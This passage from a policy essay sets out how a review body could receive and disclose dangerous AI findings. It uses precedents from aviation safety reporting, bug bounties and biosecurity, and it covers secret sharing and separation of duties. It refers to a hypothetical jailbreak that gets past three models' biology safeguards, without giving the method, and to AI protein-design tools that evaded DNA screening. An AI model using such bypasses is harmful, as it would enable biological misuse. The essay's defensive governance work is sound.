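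The charter was written for ordinary computer systems, and it is unclear whether a jailbreak would qualify. The review body can avoid most of the problem by never making a government the only recipient. If the developers and the government receive the finding on the same day, the government can't keep the flaw open by staying silent. It could still ask a developer to delay the repair, so the body should keep its deadline and have the evaluator confirm the result.

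The body has less protection when a hazard has no fix, because there may be no vendor to tell. The body could send the outline to a health department as well as a security agency, and perhaps to a second country. It could also copy the Frontier Model Forum's rule that recipients use information only for safety and security. It would have little chance of enforcing that rule against an intelligence service, but officials who wanted to prevent misuse could cite the rule.

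### Silence, controlled access or publication

If nobody knows how to fix a hazard, the body must choose whether to tell almost no one, share the finding with a limited group, or publish it. The best choice depends mainly on whether attackers would find the hazard anyway.

Suppose that silence produces no defence. A small group of vetted researchers has a 50 per cent chance of developing one in time, but sharing the finding with them adds one percentage point to the risk through leaks. Publication brings in more researchers and raises the chance of a defence to 60 per cent, but it also guarantees that attackers learn of the hazard. The chance of a successful attack would then be:

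| Chance that attackers find it anyway | Silence | Controlled access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 3.5% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 46% | 40% |

With these invented figures, publication is better than controlled access only if attackers have more than a 78 per cent chance of finding the hazard themselves. Controlled access is better than silence if that chance is above 2 per cent. The comparison assumes that somebody can run a controlled-access system, and running one was the main difficulty in a dispute over bird flu.

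In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, separately produced forms of the H5N1 flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would help someone repeat the work.

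Health officials and vaccine researchers with a good reason would still have been able to get the missing details. But no organisation had a system for deciding who qualified, and the applicants would have come from many countries. Some of those countries had supplied flu samples for research and could reasonably have objected if an American committee refused them the results. US rules also made limited sharing difficult because they generally treat government-funded research as either open or classified. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to the journal.

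In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would be better than publishing them with parts removed. The US board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its advice, supporting Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

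Supporters of publication argued that laboratories could watch for the same changes in wild viruses. Opponents feared that it would help someone make a dangerous strain. No known attack has followed, and it is hard to show that the papers prevented an outbreak, so neither side can point to a clear result. The dispute does show that controlled access is very hard to set up while people are arguing over a finished paper. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference, so the board was also trying to contain information that many specialists partly knew.

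Funders can make such disputes less likely. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* recommends that, before funding high-risk biological research, funders check whether the researchers have a plan to pause and notify them if an unexpected danger appears. Researchers should also have a plan for handling sensitive information before publication. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wrote the guidance for laboratory work, but a review body could ask the same of anyone whose search it pays for.

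Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues managed controlled access more successfully in a paper that *Science* published in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. The researchers found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the software often missed. They worked only on computers, without making any of the proteins. Before publishing, they privately told screening companies and biosecurity officials, and helped improve the software, which then caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work.

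Anyone can read the paper, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, controls access to the sensitive data and code. It sorts them into tiers by danger, checks each applicant's identity and purpose, and requires successful applicants to sign an agreement. An endowment pays for this work. The arrangement also allows for releasing information that is no longer dangerous and transferring the material if the organisation closes.

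The comparison with H5N1 isn't quite fair, because Wittmann and colleagues had a partial fix to offer. They could also identify most of the people who needed their data, whereas any country might face a flu outbreak and need the H5N1 data. But they had chosen a custodian, written the rules and found the money before the public heard about the problem. A review body should do the same before it receives its first report of a hazard that has no fix. It is too early to say how well the tiers will work, especially as someone who misused the data might never be caught.

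The body may be able to act on some hazards without sharing the details, even with vetted researchers. If better masks or cleaner indoor air would help against a new biological threat, it can urge a health department to fund them as a precaution against pandemics in general. If one developer's model makes the threat easier to carry out, the developer can restrict the model's answers on a broad subject rather than add a narrow filter that hints at the threat. Every six months, the body should reconsider any decision to stay silent, because a more capable model could make the hazard much easier for attackers to find.

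### The most optimistic person decides

Several people may hold the same finding, and any one of them can publish it. Each person estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and each makes some errors. The finding becomes public as soon as one person thinks publication is worthwhile, so the person most optimistic about publication makes the decision, even if everyone means well. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

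Suppose publishing a finding would do more harm than good, but each person who knows of it has a 16 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. One person deciding alone would publish 16 per cent of the time. If five people decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 58 per cent (1 − 0.84⁵). If they agree to follow a majority vote, the chance falls to about 3 per cent.

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. Suppose publication would do good and each of five people independently has an 84 per cent chance of recognising this. All five would agree to publish only 42 per cent of the time, so the most pessimistic person would usually keep a useful warning secret. A majority would favour publication about 97 per cent of the time.

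These figures depend on the five assessors making independent mistakes. If they all work in the same field or hear the most senior expert speak first, they are likely to be wrong together. The review body should therefore choose assessors from different backgrounds and have them record their judgements before they discuss the case. It could also require more than a simple majority to publish a method, because publishing, unlike withholding, can't be undone.

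A vote binds only those who have agreed to respect it. The body should ask each reporter who else knows about the finding and invite those people to take part, without telling them anything new. If the body decides to stay silent, it should tell the reporter why and when it will next review the decision. A reporter who hears nothing for a year may reasonably conclude that the body has forgotten the danger and decide to publish the finding.

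## Dividing the work so that no one party controls it

A reporter has to trust a review body in several ways at once. If one organisation took in the report, checked it, held the money, chose the winners and decided who heard about it, its director could abuse any of these powers, and the secrecy around the finding would help to hide the abuse. Separating the powers makes each abuse harder:

| Abuse | Example | Separation that helps |
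|---|---|---|
| Burying a report | The director closes a case that embarrasses a donor | An outside auditor has a record of every report before anyone judges it |
| Favouring friends | An assessor approves a former colleague's weak finding | The people who judge findings don't know who sent them |
| Exploiting the finding | An employee sells the method | Only the evaluator can read the method |
| Exposing the reporter | Someone tells a developer who complained about it | The people who know the name don't know the finding |
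| Refusing to pay | The body keeps both the report and the money | The people who decide awards can't keep what they save |

Separation is weakest against exploitation, because somebody has to read a method in order to test it.

Bounties remove one conflict of interest, because the people searching for flaws don't work for the developer. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, told Rethink Priorities that avoiding bad incentives was one of the largest advantages of bounties over other kinds of testing. But much of that advantage disappears if the developer decides which findings qualify.

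### Functions, information and consent

Dividing functions means giving different jobs to different organisations. For example, the organisation that holds the money doesn't judge the reports. Dividing information means letting each organisation see only the part of a case it needs. Joint consent means several organisations must agree before any of them can take a particular step.

Dividing the work among several organisations can increase the risk of a leak if each one gets a full copy of the file. The FLARE-AI form from Longpre and colleagues is useful for ordinary flaws, but it sends every recipient the whole report.

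If all five organisations had to approve a warning, any one of them could block it. The body should therefore require joint consent only for steps that spread a dangerous method or can't be undone, such as opening a sealed file. Any one organisation should be able to start a step that protects people, such as sending a developer a warning that leaves out the method.

### How US aviation separated reporting from punishment

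On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. According to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the airline, United, had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which said it didn't know what to do with the information.

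The FAA launched a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975 and received no reports in six months. Because the FAA also enforces the aviation rules, a pilot who reported a mistake would have been confessing to the agency that could suspend their licence. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) also describes how pilots and others who had helped the FAA study near collisions in the 1960s and early 1970s believed that it had then manipulated or left out their data. The Air Line Pilots Association told the FAA that if it wanted a reporting system, it could not receive the reports itself.

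The FAA turned to NASA, the US space agency, to act as what people at the time called an "honest broker". NASA also studies aviation safety but has no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

Anyone can send NASA an aviation safety report, which comes with a detachable strip for the sender's name and contact details. Analysts first pass any reports of crimes or accidents to the authorities with the name still attached. For all other reports, they can use the strip to contact the sender with questions. They then stamp the strip with the time, return it as a receipt without keeping a copy, and delete anything else that might identify the people involved. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises that the FAA will not seek these identities, and states that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

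Returning the strip protects reporters better than a promise alone, because NASA can't reveal a name it no longer has. But it leaves analysts only a short time to ask questions. Eisenbraun cites figures from 1979 showing that analysts wanted to call back about 16 per cent of reporters and reached about 70 per cent of those, so roughly one report in 20 stayed incomplete. A review body may need to ask questions for months. It can use a contact key to do so, and a payment agent to keep the name separate.

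NASA can't order anyone to remove a hazard. It sends alerts to those who can, and publishes some of the reports without names. AOPA describes how pilots complained that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were dazzling them. The FAA had approved the plant, so it might not have welcomed the complaints. NASA's staff issued an alert, the reports also reached the state's energy commission, and the plant eventually repositioned the mirrors.

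The FAA still controls two parts of the system. One is the protection it offers people who report their own violations. At first, a single timely report protected everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end this "blanket immunity" because it stopped the agency from enforcing its rules. The aviation community protested, and he settled for a compromise. Under the current policy, the FAA can still record a violation, but it won't impose a penalty if the person reported it to NASA within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.

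The FAA also pays for the system. When NASA asked for public comments on it in 2025, some people feared cuts. Wiles's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports an assurance that the review was routine. The system was still running on its fiftieth anniversary in April 2026. By then it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month.

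The Aerospace Corporation studied whether US nuclear power plants could have a similar system, and judged the aviation one successful, fairly cheap and generally acceptable to the aviation community. In a 1979 evaluation, aviation groups described significant safety benefits, but the FAA's answers were largely negative. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The stronger evidence is that people send NASA reports they would not send to the FAA. But NASA's independence and the stronger protection from penalties began at the same time, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

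A review body could not copy NASA's system exactly. NASA's analysts look for patterns across a very large number of incidents, most of them minor, so they can delete a lot of detail and still find the patterns. The employee's report is a single case, and removing the developer's name would leave nothing to investigate. Aviation groups also agreed to take part only after the FAA removed airlines' names and aircraft makes and models from the database. AI developers might ask for something similar, and a review body should refuse, because a regulator can't restrict a model it can't identify.

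### When sponsors pay and others decide

The Internet Bug Bounty separates funding from decisions about awards. It rewards people who find flaws in free software that much of the internet depends on, using a common fund that software companies pay into. HackerOne (2026) runs the scheme and publishes its rules. Researchers must report a flaw to the volunteers who maintain the software. The maintainers check the flaw, repair it, and publish a notice that rates its severity and credits the finder. The finder can claim an award only after the notice is published. A HackerOne team meets every month to issue the awards, giving 80 per cent to the finder and 20 per cent to the software project.

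Under these rules, a sponsor has no say in whether a particular flaw earns an award, and the team that hands out the money never needs to see an unrepaired flaw. The maintainers have a small conflict of interest, because they rate the severity and their project receives $2,000 of a $10,000 award, so they gain from a high rating. But a severe flaw makes their software look bad, which gives them a reason to rate it lower. The rules would not work for a hazard without a fix, because the finder could never make a claim.

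Separating the money from the decisions did not make the money reliable. CNews' *Работайте бесплатно. Крупнейшая в мире платформа для «белых» хакеров срезала выплаты* (2026), a Russian article based on reporting by The Register, gives the fall in rewards:

| Severity | Earlier reward | Later reward | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | $9,250 | $2,257 | 76% |
| High | $4,429 | $1,009 | 77% |
| Medium | $1,843 | $297 | 84% |
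| Low | $597 | $68 | 89% |

HackerOne said the reward amounts adjust automatically to what active sponsors contribute. Sponsors can't reject an individual claim, but they can lower every payment by contributing less. One researcher, Jakub Ciolek, expected about $8,500 for two flaws he reported in autumn 2025. The developers soon fixed both, but he waited months without payment, and HackerOne explained the delay only after journalists asked about it.

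HackerOne stopped accepting new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty fund on 27 March 2026. It said that AI was helping people find flaws faster than maintainers could fix them, and that it would still process the claims it already had. By then the fund had paid out more than $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The pause also affected projects that had no say in it. Node.js, whose software runs many websites, had relied on the fund since 2016 and had to suspend its own bounty, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

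A review body could avoid the sudden cuts by paying from money already in escrow. It would also need a way to keep accepting warnings when it stops taking new bounty claims. HackerOne could pause safely because researchers were already reporting flaws to the maintainers. If a review body stopped taking reports, people with catastrophic findings might have nowhere else to report them.

### When one firm does everything

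The Zero Day Initiative, owned by the security company Trend Micro, does nearly all of the work itself. A researcher sends it an unpublished software flaw. Its staff reproduce the flaw, decide what it is worth and make an offer. If the researcher accepts, the Initiative reports the flaw to the vendor, normally allowing 120 days for a repair before it publishes. Meanwhile, Trend Micro benefits from buying the flaw by giving its customers filters that block attacks using it.

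This is simple for the researcher, who deals with one buyer and doesn't have to chase the vendor. It's also clear who is responsible if something goes wrong. The firm sees the details before it makes an offer, so it could cheat, but it has been buying flaws since 2005, and researchers would stop selling to it if it became known for stealing their work.

That discipline is much weaker for catastrophic findings. Most reporters would deal with the buyer only once, and secrecy might stop them from warning others about bad treatment. A firm that bought the shared jailbreak could also sell early protection to one developer while the other two remained exposed. A firm that sells services to AI developers would be a poor recipient for evidence that one of its clients had hidden a test result.

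### A design with five organisations

A review body could combine the useful parts of these schemes by dividing its work among five organisations with separate boards and staff:

| Organisation | What it sees | What it decides | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The short first message, the contact key and the fingerprint of the full report | Whether the report passes triage, and which specialist gets it | Read the full report, or close a case without telling the auditor |
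| Evaluation | The full report, without the reporter's name | Whether the finding is real and how severe it is | Set the award, or choose who hears of the finding |
| Funding | Total spending over several years | How much money to commit in advance | See a case, choose a winner or take back committed money |
| Awards | The evaluator's certificate and the dated receipts | The published bounty tiers and each reporter's share | Read the method, or keep money it doesn't award |
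| Onward disclosure | The severity, the systems affected and a locked copy of the method | Who hears of the finding, when and in how much detail | Open the locked copy, or extend an embargo beyond the published limit |

The onward disclosure organisation can send out a method without being able to read it. The evaluator encrypts the method separately for each affected developer, and only that developer has the key to its copy. The disclosure organisation receives the encrypted files and decides when to send them. A dishonest evaluator could still contact somebody directly, but it would have to break its contract to do so.

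Each organisation should use its own number for a case, so that someone who stole records from two of them could not easily match the records. The payment agent is separate from all five organisations and holds the escrow account.

An auditor holds the list that links the case numbers. Intake sends the auditor each report's fingerprint on the day it arrives, before anyone has judged the report. Once a month, the auditor publishes all the new fingerprints. These mean nothing to other people, but a reporter can look for their own. If it's missing, the reporter knows that intake has lost or hidden the report. The auditor can inspect any organisation's records and check a sample of rejected reports, but can't approve a finding or change an award.

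Reporters should receive the address of an appeals panel with their first receipt, so that they don't have to ask the organisation they are complaining about for it. The panel's members should not work for any of the five organisations.

Running five organisations would be expensive for a body that might confirm only a few findings a year. If it had to combine two of them, evaluation and awards would probably be the safest pair, because the evaluator's certificate already determines most of the award. Intake and onward disclosure would be the worst pair, because the same people could then decide that a report wasn't worth pursuing and that nobody needed to hear about it. Funding should stay separate from everything else.

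### Splitting the key to a file

The body will sometimes need to keep a dangerous file for years. A single theft exposes the file if one organisation keeps it, but if the body destroys it, nobody can consult it when a defence becomes possible. With secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the body can encrypt the file and split the key among several custodians so that none of them can open it alone.

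The method relies on the fact that three points determine a curve of the form *a* + *bx* + *cx*². Suppose the key is 7. A computer picks a random curve that starts at 7, such as 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*², and gives each of five custodians one value:

| Custodian (*x*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 12 | 23 | 40 | 63 | 92 |

Any three custodians can work out where the curve starts, which gives them the key. For custodians 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. If only custodians 1 and 2 cooperate, they get −33 plus a third share they don't know, so they can't determine the key. Real systems use much larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

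The body can choose how many custodians must cooperate. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, and a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when the body needs the file:

| Custodians needed, out of five | Chance that an attacker can open the file | Chance that the body can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (each holds the whole key) | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
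| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Giving all five custodians a full copy of the file carries the same 23 per cent risk as giving each of them the whole key. Requiring all five to cooperate almost eliminates theft, but the body would fail to open the file about two times in five. Given these figures, requiring three of the five is a sensible compromise.

The calculation assumes that the custodians fail independently. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that a single event compromises them all, such as a flaw in shared software, the risk under the three-of-five rule rises from 0.12 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. The custodians should therefore use different software and suppliers, and preferably operate in different countries. A university, a bank and a public archive would be better choices than three AI safety charities with the same donor.

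The risk also grows over time. If each custodian has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised in a single year, and an attacker keeps every stolen share, the attacker has about a 32 per cent chance of collecting three within ten years. The custodians can reduce this risk by refreshing their shares every year. They add values from a new random curve that starts at zero, which changes every share but leaves the key the same, and then delete the old shares. An attacker would then have to steal three shares in the same year, and the ten-year risk falls to about 1.2 per cent.

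Secret sharing protects files, but not what people remember. The specialist who read the report and the person who submitted it can still describe it to someone. Whoever split the key could also have kept a copy. When three custodians agree to open the file, somebody will see all of it, so they should first agree on who that will be and why that person needs to see it.

### The three cases in a divided system

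Handling the shared jailbreak involves all five organisations. Intake learns that someone has a way past the biology safeguards of three named models, and sends the fingerprint to the auditor. The evaluator reproduces the method and certifies that it works on three developers' models, without describing the method in the certificate. Under the tiers suggested earlier, the finding is worth $300,000. The awards organisation checks that nobody has an earlier receipt and instructs the payment agent. The onward disclosure organisation sends each developer its locked copy at the same hour.

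Suppose one of the three developers supplies a quarter of the money. It will learn of the finding as a recipient, but it can't reduce the award, ask for an early copy or persuade the evaluator to lower the severity rating in return for next year's contribution. Once the finding is public, the developer may well guess how much the reporter earned. The main remaining danger is the evaluator's staff, who know a working method, so only a few named people should run the tests, on computers that record what they do.

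The employee's report depends even more on separation, because the accused developer has an interest in every decision. Intake checks for conflicts of interest before it chooses a specialist. The evaluator sees the documents and a lawyer's confirmation that the employee held the relevant job, but not the employee's name. The awards organisation doesn't need to know which developer the report concerns. The onward disclosure organisation tells a regulator before it tells the developer. If intake tried to suppress the report to help the company, the employee could see that the fingerprint was missing and complain to the appeals panel.

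Dividing the work can also put this employee at greater risk. The test result, the report date and the employee's profession might each be harmless alone but identify the employee when combined. If three organisations each hold one of these facts, the developer can look for clues in three places. The auditor should check which combinations of facts each organisation holds and tell them to delete anything they no longer need.

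For the hazard without a fix, the body should leave most of its organisations out. No advertised bounty applies, so the funding and awards organisations don't need to know the report exists. Intake receives the outline, and the evaluator's experts assess separate parts of it. If the hazard seems real, the body splits the key to the full file among the five custodians. The onward disclosure organisation then decides whether to recommend a general precaution or ask the custodians to open the file for vetted researchers. Since it hasn't read the file, it has to rely on the evaluator's judgement of how likely others are to find the hazard. It should get a second opinion on that likelihood before deciding to stay silent.

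### Delay and blurred responsibility

A divided body will usually be slower than one firm. If intake, evaluation and onward disclosure each took four days, the developers would not hear about a finding for twelve days. Some findings are too urgent for that, so a specialist at any of these three organisations should be able to send a same-day warning that names the system and the kind of harm but not the method. The other two would review the warning within 48 hours and could withdraw it. NASA does something similar with urgent aviation reports, which it passes on promptly after removing the names.

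Some of these warnings will be false, but withdrawing one is much easier than recalling a leaked method. In the employee's case, the warning should go only to the regulator.

Dividing the work also makes it easier for each party to blame another. The flaws Ciolek reported went through the software's developers, who fixed them promptly, and HackerOne, which was late paying him from a fund that depended on sponsors. He could not make any of these parties pay. A review body should put one named person in charge of each stage, with a deadline. If the deadline passes, the case should go automatically to the auditor, who tells the reporter which organisation has the case.

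### Collusion and shared funders

The people qualified to work for these organisations may know each other well, especially in a small field such as AI biosecurity. An evaluator and an awards official could agree to approve a friend's worthless finding. With only a few awards a year, the auditor can check every one and ask a second evaluator to repeat the test.

Wrongful rejections are harder to detect. If the auditor samples a tenth of 995 rejected reports, there is a 90 per cent chance that the sample will not include a particular genuine finding that someone deliberately rejected. The reporter is more likely to notice, so the right of appeal matters more than a larger audit. The body could also bar staff from moving directly between the five organisations, though in a field this small that might leave some posts empty.

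Separate organisations are not very independent if they all need money from the same source. NASA's analysts work for a system that the FAA funds, and the sponsors of the Internet Bug Bounty could lower every award by contributing less. A review body could limit any one funder to a quarter of the budget. The auditor should have a different source of money, such as an endowment, because it is the most likely to annoy the others. These limits would make fundraising harder, and a new body with a single willing donor might have to accept the dependence for a while and disclose it.

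### Extra people, and a government that demands the file

Dividing the work means more people know that a finding exists, even if only the evaluator can read the method. If three people at each of the five organisations handle a case, any of those fifteen might mention that something serious has turned up in a particular field. This risk is tolerable for the jailbreak, because many people already look for such methods. For the hazard without a fix, the body can reduce the risk by involving fewer organisations, as described above, and by using categories so broad that most of the staff learn almost nothing.

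A government might order the body to hand over a finding or a reporter's name. Spreading the custodians across several countries makes this harder, since one government may not be able to compel three of them. But the government could instead question the evaluator or the reporter, who may remember enough that it wouldn't need the file.

Legal protection helps, but usually has exceptions. NASA gives the authorities the names in reports about crimes and accidents. AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* describes a newer FAA order that keeps safety information from a separate partnership with the aviation industry out of freedom-of-information releases. The order does not cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct. An exemption from public release also does not by itself protect information from a court order.

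A review body protects reporters best by keeping only the information it needs, as NASA does when it returns the identification strip. It should delete contact details once a case and any appeal are over, but not once it has received an order to produce them, because destroying evidence could then be a crime. The payment agent may have to keep tax records for years, so a reporter who wants a reward can't have the same protection as one who doesn't. The body should explain this difference before the reporter gives anyone their name.
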